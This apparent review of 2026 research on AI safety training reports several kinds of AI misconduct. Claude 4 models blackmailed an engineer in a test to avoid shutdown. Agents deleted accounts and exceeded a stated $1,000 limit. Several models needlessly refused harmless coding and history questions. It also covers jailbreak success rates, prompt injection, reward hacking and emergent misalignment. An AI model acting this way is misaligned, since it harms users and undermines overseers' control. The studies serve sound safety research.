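Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that extending refusal to agents is a mistake in principle. Harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognise it from examples. The harm in an action often depends on permission. If auth(a) is the authority that action a uses and A is the authority the user has granted, the action goes too far when

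auth(a) ⊈ A

which means that it uses some authority outside the grant. A command to delete a customer's account is proper if an administrator has decided to close it, and improper if the user only wanted to see how deletion works. The command is identical in both cases. Li and Zhao say that neither the grant nor the true source of an instruction appears in the text the model reads, so training can only teach it superficial signs of danger.

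Li and Zhao also object that refusal is all or nothing. An agent asked to tidy one folder should usually do so, but without taking access to the whole account. This is the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. An ordinary refusal test cannot detect a breach of this principle, because it records that the agent helped with a harmless request whether the agent had access to one folder or to everything. Li and Zhao would have a separate program hold the agent's permissions and check each call against them before it runs.

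The evidence comes from three earlier studies. In one, developers had trained a model to reject prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an agent reads. On attacks that lacked the usual warning signs, the trained model deleted accounts 78% of the time, although the original model had refused. Models with such training also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original. In another study, frontier models without this extra training used only the access they needed on fewer than 15% of requests, even when nobody was attacking them.

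Li and Zhao draw two testable claims from this. The first is that safety training can make a model less safe. The account deletions show that this can happen, but not that it usually does. Nawal and colleagues found the opposite effect in a small experiment. They fine-tuned their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. The examples contained no tool calls, so any change in tool use had to come from transfer.

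| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 51% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 85% | 30% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 90% | 28% |

These three models still called the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests. The results for the other four were unclear because one called the tool less often for harmless requests, two stopped calling it for them, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. The researchers trained each model only once, so the experiment shows that written refusals can transfer to actions, but not how reliably.

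The input sometimes includes information about authority, contrary to the second claim, which holds that no training on inputs and outputs can make an agent's actions safe because that information is missing. In the money-transfer study, the prompt stated the $1,000 limit, and the models exceeded it anyway. Models can also act on such information. When Cartagena and Teixeira told their six models to check authorisation and not to open personal data without permission, the share of runs without a forbidden call rose by 15 to 42 points. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to use excessive access also suggests that developers can improve this behaviour, although comparing two finished models does not isolate the effect of training.

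The claim is stronger where the model has no access to the grant. An agent cannot learn from training whether the person typing is allowed to close a particular account, so a check outside the model is the better safeguard there. That check cannot replace refusal, however, because a user may have every permission needed for a harmful task. For example, someone allowed to send company email can ask an agent to send a fraudulent invoice. In the web-page experiment, the tool only read a public page, and the harm lay in what the user wanted to do with it. Li and Zhao's own definition of a safe action excludes obeying such a malicious request, but comparing auth(a) with A would not detect it.

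External checks also protect only against what their rules cover. When Cartagena and Teixeira used software to block forbidden calls and remove personal data from the results, leaks fell by 6 to 31 points under the neutral prompt. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the study was too small to detect a drop of less than about 10 points. An action the rules didn't cover would therefore have gone ahead unless the model declined it. It is hard to write rules that cover enough for open-ended tasks, and Li and Zhao list specifying A for such tasks as an unsolved problem.

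## What kinds of safety training carry over to unfamiliar situations?

Training on written refusals can make a model use tools less often for harmful requests, even when the training examples contain no tool calls. Researchers have recently tried to increase this transfer by showing models good behaviour, explaining the reasons for it, training them on documents about how they should act, or teaching them to reason about safety before they answer.

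### The gap in Claude 4's safety training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a failure in its Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, a model handling a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic calls this agentic misalignment, in which an agent chooses a harmful action because it would protect the agent or its goal. Nobody asks the model to do harm, so it has no request to refuse.

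Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, training in other skills might have had harmful side effects, or the safety data might have left a gap in which the model reverted to behaviour learned in pretraining. They favour the third explanation. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety data were conversations without tools, which had been enough when people mainly used the models to chat. In the email test, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go.

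Two experiments support this view. In a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its safety training seems tied to the character of Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI also reduced misalignment, even though the stories did not target blackmail and the later fine-tuning stayed the same.

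The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. In one experiment, misalignment kept falling during reinforcement learning (RL), but the training used only tasks meant to make the model less harmful. The experiment therefore could not show whether training on coding or other skills had contributed to the problem.

### Demonstrations with and without reasons

Anthropic first tried training on scenarios that resembled the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the AI declined the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

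The researchers then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario with an extra instruction in the system prompt. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to act openly and to leave final decisions to people. In these responses, the AI still declined the unethical option, but it tended to discuss its values instead of ignoring the temptation. Training on the responses with the instruction removed cut misalignment to about 3%, and expanding the dataset to about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

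Choosing training examples only by the actions they show therefore misses much of what a model learns from them. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, found a similar problem with bad examples. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of agents in conflict made it more misaligned, even after Dixit removed every hostile action from the records.

Safe behaviour may also be harder to learn from demonstrations than ordinary skill. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, describe the difficulty with a Lipschitz constant. If f(Q) is the best way to carry out task Q, the constant is the largest value, over all pairs of tasks, of

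‖f(Q₁) − f(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

When two similar tasks can require very different behaviour, examples of one reveal less about the other. Slutzky and colleagues proved that, for a class of simple control problems, a safety requirement can arbitrarily increase the constant that measures how much the required behaviour changes between similar tasks.

They also trained agents, including a simulated drone and a Llama 3.2 model that managed customer records, to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but on new tasks the safe one was considerably harder. The proof covers linear systems, not language models. The experiments measured how far an agent departed from its teacher rather than how much harm it did.

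### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Anthropic's most efficient dataset consisted of conversations in which a user, not an AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. For example, a security engineer at an electricity network asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude analyses the risks but leaves the decision to the people responsible. The dataset contained no scenarios in which an AI had to act, yet 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misalignment as much as the 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

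The advice data also gave better results on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in other ways, but the experiments on Sonnet 4 suggest a similar pattern. Training on a test can remove the visible failure without correcting the wider problem, which makes the test less useful for detecting that problem.

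To find out why the advice worked, the researchers left out steps in the process that produced it.

| Advice data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Full process | About 1% |
| Without rewriting the user's questions | 2% |
| Without rewriting Claude's answers | 19% |

The difference between the first two rows is within the margin of error. The advice conversations had little effect unless Claude first reread each one alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Their effect therefore came mainly from the quality of the answers.

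The advice is closer in subject to the tests than its format suggests. Anthropic generated the dilemmas from a summary of the behaviour it wanted to prevent, in which a model takes extreme action to advance its own interests. Many of the dilemmas concern breaking rules or evading oversight. The experiment shows that lessons about these subjects can carry over from advice to action, but it is weaker evidence about unrelated kinds of harm.

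### Learning the constitution from documents

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the model's default behaviour. Before fine-tuning the model as an assistant, they trained it on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, written in the style of pretraining text. They added fictional stories in which an AI behaves well and the narrator explains its decisions.

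After training on a large set of such documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The 65% starting rate is not comparable with the earlier 22%, because it covers only blackmail and these models received only general chat fine-tuning afterwards. Blackmail continued to fall as the researchers increased the documents to about 350 million tokens.

Models learned the facts of the constitution better from training on documents than from training on conversations with the same content. Models that recalled it more accurately also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite it. But their answers still depended on whether a question asked about Claude's beliefs or "your" beliefs. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same gap, so it did not fully identify with the character in the documents.

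The researchers next checked whether later training would erase the effect. They trained three of four versions of a small Claude model on the constitution documents, then gave all four the same reinforcement learning on avoiding harm. The three kept their advantage over the fourth throughout this training.

### More varied safety data

Most of Anthropic's existing RL tasks for avoiding harm consisted of a harmful request with little or no system prompt. Kutasov and colleagues left the requests unchanged but added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools. Although the tools were never useful for the request, performance on the misalignment tests improved faster when training included these tasks.

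Anthropic's introduction to the work says that this training "substantially" reduced misalignment, whereas the detailed results describe the improvement as small but significant. The researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment does not show which change helped. The tools could plausibly have had an effect even if unused, since making tools visible reduced refusals in all eight models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested.

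Work at OpenAI also supports training on realistic situations from several fields. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded traits that benefit people and found improvements across dozens of tests outside the training domains. They also compared two models that received the same data for 95% of the training computation. For the remaining 5%, one model received standard RL data and the other received health conversations with rewards for beneficial behaviour. They conclude that rewarding beneficial behaviour in one subject can have effects well beyond it.

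Kutasov and colleagues do not present their methods as a complete solution, and they do not expect the methods to prevent reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but these cover only a few scenarios. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the results may differ for other developers' models and training processes. The researchers also cannot fully explain why documents work better than chat.

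### Model spec midtraining

Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used it to teach models the contents of a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave and, in some versions, why. They then fine-tuned the models on conversations that showed how to apply the spec.

Their argument is that demonstrations leave the intended lesson open. Suppose a model learns from conversations to prefer cream cheese to Brie. The examples fit a general preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or a taste in cheese and nothing more. A simplified way to describe the model's inference is Bayes' rule:

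P(lesson | examples) ∝ P(examples | lesson) · P(lesson)

If two lessons predict the training examples equally well, those examples don't change the odds between them. Midtraining can change the odds beforehand. If documents about affordability raise the odds in favour of the affordability lesson from 1:1 to 9:1, the odds will still be 9:1 after any number of cheese examples that both lessons predict equally well.

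Li and colleagues tested this with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American culture. They then trained both on the same cheese conversations. The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

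For a more realistic test, the researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They fine-tuned models on single exchanges without tools, then tested them in email scenarios like Anthropic's. The table includes a comparison with deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of fine-tuning a model on reasoning about its written policy.

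| Model | Original misalignment | Deliberative alignment | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to these results. With midtraining, Qwen2.5 32B needed about one-fortieth as much fine-tuning data to reach comparable performance. This advantage can disappear when data are plentiful. Qwen3 32B approached zero misalignment without midtraining when it had enough fine-tuning examples that included reasoning. The spec also addressed the motives that the test was designed to provoke, so the training transferred across settings more than across subjects.

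Li and colleagues also compared specs that contained the same five rules. Adding either explanations or more detailed sub-rules reduced misalignment. Explanations did more to prevent models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5 32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules.

### OpenAI's weaker result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports much less transfer. The researchers used documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). Tice and colleagues had trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When they made about 1% of the training text stories and articles about AI that makes good decisions, the share of bad choices on two-option questions fell from 45% to 9%. On questions for which they wrote no matching documents,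 it fell from 40% to 6%.

OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of these documents, or about 340 million tokens. A second copy received documents in which AI makes bad decisions, and a third received neither set. OpenAI then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning, without any safety training.

On the original two-option questions, the model trained on good examples scored best and the one trained on bad examples scored worst. The gaps were smaller than in the earlier study, perhaps partly because all three models already scored well. In conversational tests, the two models trained on documents usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third model. OpenAI suggests that the documents' subject, alignment, may have mattered more than whether the AI in them behaved well. In tests of agents, which covered secret rule-breaking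 and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the models' average scores did not differ significantly.

The studies differed in the documents, the later training and the tests.

| Study | Documents | Later training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution and stories | General chat | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
| Li and colleagues | Discussions of a model spec | Conversations that follow the spec | Misalignment fell from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% |
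| OpenAI | Stories and articles about AI decisions | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | No significant average change in agents |

These results are compatible. Li and colleagues found a large effect only when they combined documents with demonstrations of the same principles, and OpenAI left out such demonstrations to isolate the effect of the documents. OpenAI's documents also described what fictional AI systems did, rather than the principles that the model being trained should follow. On the test closest to Anthropic's, a version of the blackmail scenario, OpenAI's model did behave better after training on good examples than after training on bad ones.

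The absence of safety training cannot explain the whole difference, because Anthropic's documents reduced blackmail after only general chat fine-tuning. However, that chat data came from Anthropic's regular training and may have included some examples of safe behaviour. The amount of text probably does not explain the difference either, since Anthropic saw clear gains with collections of a similar size. The most likely causes are the content of the documents and the choice of tests. Training OpenAI's model on documents about its own spec, and then on matching conversations, would help separate these two causes.

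Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a partial replication in Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on advice conversations improved the model's behaviour in all four unfamiliar settings tested, two of which involved agents. Midtraining on documents about Gemini's traits improved behaviour in most of these settings and often added to the benefit of fine-tuning on the conversations.

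The midtraining worked only after weeks of failed attempts, many of which severely damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Google DeepMind also found that a model can look safer because it has lost the ability to use tools and makes up a reason for not acting. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data helped to prevent this. One early version responded even to "What is 1+1?" with a request for clarification, because too many of its training examples did the same. To catch such habits, the researchers used a language model to search the training data for over-represented patterns.

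### Reasoning from safety guidelines

A model that has learned to refuse by imitation may react to familiar wording without considering what the user wants. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained Llama 3.1 models to work through a request before answering. Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4o receives a harmful request with a set of guidelines. It writes out its reasoning, gives the reasoning a safety score and refuses.
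2. Other models discard responses that ignore the guidelines or fail to refuse.
3. The researchers remove the guidelines from the prompts and fine-tune Llama on the remaining responses.

The comparison models learned short refusals to the same requests. Both kinds of training nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests. The table shows the average success rate, calculated from the published figures, of four kinds of jailbreak that did not appear in training.

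| Model and training | 800 harmful requests | 5,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, short refusals | 58% | 61% |
| 8B, reasoning | 24% | 16% |
| 70B, short refusals | 77% | 69% |
| 70B, reasoning | 33% | 15% |

Training on six times as many short refusals made little difference, whereas training on more examples with reasoning helped both models. The larger dataset also contained more harmless requests, so any difference between the two columns can't be attributed to the number of refusals alone.

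Wang and colleagues argue that models trained on short refusals already have the necessary knowledge but do not use it reliably. When they sampled up to 128 responses to each attack and counted the attack as successful only if every response was harmful, success rates fell sharply. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model with only a 5% chance of refusing each time would have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹²⁸) of refusing at least once in 128 independent attempts.

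A model's final response did not always follow from its reasoning. In an earlier version of the method, a model could rate its own reasoning as completely unsafe and still give the harmful answer. Requiring it to base the answer on the score reduced the success rate of one jailbreak from 11% to 4.5%. Ren and colleagues found that training on long mathematical reasoning made models comply with harmful requests more often, so the content of the reasoning also matters.

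Even with the method, an automated attack that adapts its wording succeeded against the 70B model in 58% of cases. Adding a guideline to the prompt reduced this to 4%, but the researchers wrote that guideline after studying successful attacks of the same kind. On Llama 3 8B, two existing methods that change the model's internal activity also resisted the unfamiliar jailbreaks better. Average scores on coding, mathematics and tool use rose slightly, but those tasks do not test whether a model refuses harmless requests.

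Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, measured that drawback in a newer model, Qwen3.6 27B, which generated its own safety training data from a spec. The model wrote pairs of dilemmas that differed in one important fact, such as whether an agent had permission to act. It then answered each of about 14,000 prompts 16 times with the spec included in the prompt, and judged its own answers. The researchers removed the spec from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the best answers, including the reasoning. All the training examples were single exchanges.

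| Test | Original | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic misalignment | 79.1% | 3.8% |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks (average score) | 22.6 | 14.8 |
| AgentHarm, harmless tasks (average score) | 76.6 | 76.7 |
| Harmless requests refused | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 85.2% | 82.0% |

The improvement was much larger in dilemmas that resembled the subject of the training than in AgentHarm, where a user asks an agent to do something harmful. Over-refusal did not increase, but the model's score on the science questions fell by about three points.

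When Zhang and colleagues removed the spec's chapter on being helpful, misalignment fell further, but the score on harmless agent tasks dropped from 76.6 to 66.8. Much of the safety gain depended on the model reasoning at the time of use. With reasoning switched off, the trained model's misalignment rate was 38.4%, still well below the original model's 84.0% under the same condition.

### Practice on misleading questions

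Safety training might also benefit from practice at recognising misleading questions. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 72,000 examples from a Chinese forum known for trick questions. One question is whether a person whose wallet became lighter after shopping is now healthier. Each model was given only the question during training, with guidance from a copy of itself that also had a hint about the trick.

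Some models then received ordinary safety training on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,500 harmless ones about sensitive subjects, with no jailbreaks. The table averages results for the three models over three jailbreak tests and one test of 250 harmless requests.

| Training | Unsafe or borderline responses to jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62% | 4.3% |
| Trick questions only | 53% | 2.8% |
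| Safety examples only | 53% | 6.9% |
| Trick questions, then safety examples | 41% | 8.5% |

On average, the trick questions improved resistance to jailbreaks as much as the safety examples did, and they reduced needless refusals. Using both worked best against jailbreaks, with lower rates of unsafe responses than safety examples alone in all nine combinations of model and test. It also produced the most needless refusals, but the increase over safety examples alone was only 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points per model, or two to five of the 250 requests. Wang and colleagues trained each version once, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

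It is less certain that the tricks themselves caused the improvement. The experiment had no comparison group trained on ordinary questions with the same method. About 1% of the trick questions also concerned safety, and the researchers did not repeat the training without those questions.

Their mathematical argument predicts that the benefit will depend on how closely the practice resembles the later disguise. In a simplified model of the network's internal activity, they limit how much a disguise can change the way the network represents a harmful request:

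change ≤ ρ · (a · cos α + L · sin α)

Here ρ is the size of the change in surface features, such as wording and framing. The angle α is 0° if practice covered all of that change and 90° if it covered none. a falls as the model gets better at the trick questions, and L measures the model's sensitivity to kinds of variation it did not practise on. If ρ and L are both 1 and a is 0.1, the limit is 0.1 with full coverage and 0.78 at 45°, where practice covers half of the squared change, so partial coverage may guarantee little. The researchers did not measure these quantities in real models.

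The models' written reasoning gives some indication of what changed. After safety training, models identified the user's real request about equally often whether or not they had practised on the trick questions. Those that had practised were 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to apply a safety rule before any harmful planning. As in the studies of low-resource languages and tool use, the main difference was whether the model acted on what it had recognised.

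The benefit shrank when Wang and colleagues added the trick questions to a stronger method, which trains models to check whether responses are safe and then applies RL. The rate of unsafe or borderline responses fell from 17.4% to 15.1% on average, but rose by 2.6 and 6.5 points in two of the nine combinations of model and test. With this method, the trick questions also reduced needless refusals from 4.2% to 3.1%.

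## When does training attach behaviour to the wrong cue or spread it too far?

Training a model on advice conversations and documents about good conduct can change how it behaves in settings those texts don't cover. Unwanted behaviour can spread in the same way. A model may connect a behaviour with an accidental feature of its training examples, such as their vocabulary, and then produce the behaviour wherever that feature appears. Training on a narrow task, such as writing faulty code, may also change how the model behaves in general.

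### Accidental cues in post-training data

Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. Each dataset also has its own style, which a model can learn from too. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding dataset whose prompts are unusually formal. A model trained on it may learn to treat formal language as a request for code. This unintended lesson fits the examples, and the other datasets may contain nothing to correct it.

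Recent commercial models seem to tie some behaviour to the wrong cue. When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it said this was incorrect and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. The model could do the sum, but something in the question prompted it to contradict the user. Small changes in wording switched the error on and off. Haiku 4.5 rejected "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but "Is it true that 2+5=7?" in none of 20. The researchers found no clear pattern of grammar or formatting that separated the wordings, so the cue is still unknown.

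In another example, a user told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room and that his friend was crying. The model could respond as if this were an amusing riddle whose answer was a donkey. Solving riddles and correcting mistakes are useful behaviours, but here the wrong inputs triggered them.

### Needless refusals

Refusal can also become attached to the wrong cue, which leads to over-refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming task whose function names contained financial words such as "invoice" and "voucher". GPT-5.1 refused a legitimate educational question about the Holocaust. Both requests shared surface features with requests that models should refuse.

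Murray and colleagues found these cases with an automated search called SURF. It starts from a written description of a failure, generates prompts with many different features, and concentrates on the features that most often lead to that failure. They then examined 75 outputs from the search for each model and type of failure. Needless refusals made up 100% of these outputs for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini, 13% for Gemini 3 and 1% for Opus 4.5.

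The search keeps only the prompts that score worst, so these percentages do not estimate how often the models refuse harmless requests in ordinary use. A result of 100% means that the search found enough failures to fill its list, even if real users rarely write such prompts.

But the failures were repeatable. The researchers took 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 responses to every version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent and fell only slightly after rewording. The main exception was the unnecessary use of mathematics, which was rare even with the original prompts.

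Most of these tests used a single prompt with no context. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts for its Claude models greatly reduced the failures, though some remained. People who use a chatbot with a detailed system prompt will therefore probably see fewer failures than developers who send prompts without one.

### Tracing failures to the training data

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of commercial models, so the explanation for their failures is an inference. Murray and colleagues tested that explanation on Tülu 3, a family of models whose developer, Ai2, has released all the post-training data. A second tool, TURF, starts from a bad response, finds the 1,000 training responses that most resemble the unwanted behaviour, and counts which features are most common in their prompts.

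Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate vocabulary. TURF found such vocabulary 831 times among the 1,000 closest matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

A few training examples can be enough to attach behaviour to the wrong cue. Only 220 of about 940,000 training prompts teach Tülu 3 who made it, yet it sometimes credited Ai2 with other companies' models. Tülu 3 also refused a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13, possibly because its training data contain several examples in which the assistant declines to give technical details of that phone. Those examples seem to have been about protecting confidential information, but the model may have learned to refuse questions that mention the phone.

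The researchers also retrained models on altered data, because a match between data and behaviour does not prove that the data caused the behaviour. One of Tülu 3's datasets has about 11,000 prompts that teach it to challenge users' mistakes. About 250 of them teach it to correct false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

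Removing some of the false claims from the training data made these wrong denials less common, as did adding questions in the same form about true inventions. Every version of the model still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so these changes weakened the accidental link without losing the intended behaviour.

Larger models and further training were less reliable remedies. The 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3 learned from the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, and all three picked up the accidental links the researchers measured, though the smallest did so most consistently. Later preference training and reinforcement learning (RL) strengthened some links and weakened others in ways the researchers could not predict.

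Accidental cues can also distort benchmark scores, which may explain some of the sensitivity to format that studies have found. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of the data-extraction exercises Tülu 3 was trained on, which ask for very short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often with no working, and its performance fell by 14%. The same change had little effect on Qwen2 7B, which had not been trained on Tülu 3's data.

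### Reinforcement learning can select an existing behaviour

Later training can also make an existing link between cue and behaviour much stronger. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models to show how this could happen. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response y to an input x. They treat a model as a mixture of N policies:

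π_w(y | x) = Σ wᵢ · πᵢ(y | x)

Here πᵢ is one policy and wᵢ is its weight, the probability that the model follows it. A policy is conditional if it behaves differently on different kinds of input. Training might improve the policies themselves or change only their weights.

The researchers taught Gemma 3 1B two policies, using multiple-choice science questions labelled either A or B. The same questions appeared under both labels, so neither label was harder. The "Alice" policy answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the "Bob" policy did the opposite. After supervised fine-tuning on equal numbers of examples from each policy, the model followed each about half the time.

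They then used RL on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to follow Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. Training under label B instead produced the reverse.

The mathematics of a simplified version shows why. Suppose that the policies are fixed and that training adjusts only a number ηᵢ for each, with wᵢ proportional to exp(ηᵢ). If rᵢ is the average reward of policy i and R is the average reward of the whole mixture, then

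rate of change of ηᵢ = wᵢ · (rᵢ − R)

Suppose a model mixes two policies, Alice and Bob, each with a weight of one half. Under label A, Alice earns a reward of 0.6 and Bob earns nothing. The average reward is 0.3, so Alice's η rises at a rate of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Alice's weight keeps growing until Bob's has almost disappeared. Only Bob answered questions with label B, so the model loses that behaviour even though no RL example used label B.

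Barzdukas and colleagues designed the model to fail this way, and they do not expect natural failures to resemble it closely. They put the refusals into the model themselves, and neither policy answered under both labels, so RL had no generally helpful behaviour to select. The experiment shows that rewards can rise in training while performance collapses elsewhere, but it does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary post-training.

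The effect also appeared in a larger model and without the artificial labels. In Gemma 3 27B, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% under the trained label and fell from 44% to zero under the other. In a version without labels, Gemma 3 4B had to distinguish science questions from reading-comprehension questions by their content. RL on the reading questions raised accuracy on them from 17% to 34%, but accuracy on the science questions fell from 37% to zero.

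In another version, one policy reasoned in English and answered correctly under label A, while the other reasoned in Chinese and answered correctly under label B. RL under label B rewarded only the final answer, but under label A the share of responses with Chinese reasoning rose from 40% to 95% and accuracy fell from 55% to 11%. RL had selected a whole pattern of behaviour, including the reasoning language, which the reward did not measure.

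The problem is worse when several policies earn the same reward in training. For example, a third policy, "Carol", could answer correctly under both labels. RL under label A would then give Carol and Alice the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that, in the simplified model, when two policies are equally rewarded, the one that starts with more weight extends its lead. If Alice starts ahead, training widens its lead over Carol, even though the developer wants Carol. Rewards from one setting therefore may not be enough to select behaviour that also works in another.

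### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained to behave badly on a narrow task also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. The fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model gave none. The rate for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

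Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on examples where the user asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. The failure also differs from a jailbreak, because the models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests.

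Susceptibility varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and invented facts. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. If a behaviour's rate was r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its shift was

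Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

For example, a rise from 50% to 70% gives a shift of 0.4, because it covers 40% of the possible increase. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relation to model size. The two newest models changed least, whereas Betley and colleagues had found the effect clearest in the most capable models.

Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on capability tests, so some of its errors may reflect reduced ability. Qwen3.8 27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left important parts of most of its layers untouched. This may be why it changed so little, rather than because it is resistant to learning bad behaviour.

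Domingues and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on the eight original questions from Betley and colleagues. The resulting misalignment rate tracked the overall size of the shift reasonably well (a correlation of 0.84) but was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on these questions, yet it shifted discrimination by 0.18. A short general test can therefore miss a substantial change.

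Researchers disagree about why the effect occurs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) links it to a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that exist before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%. This is good evidence that the directions help cause the behaviour.

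*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations treat models too much like people and depend on subjectively defined changes to the models' internal activity. It argues that researchers should explain the effect through the training data and general principles of generalisation. The two approaches are compatible, since a model could generalise from its data through these internal directions. However, a developer can't predict which new dataset will activate the directions from finding them alone.

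### Repairs that leave a cue behind

Fixes for emergent misalignment can turn a broad failure into one that depends on a cue. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three fixes: mixing good data with the bad data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn to misbehave without such an instruction. Developers remove the instruction before use.

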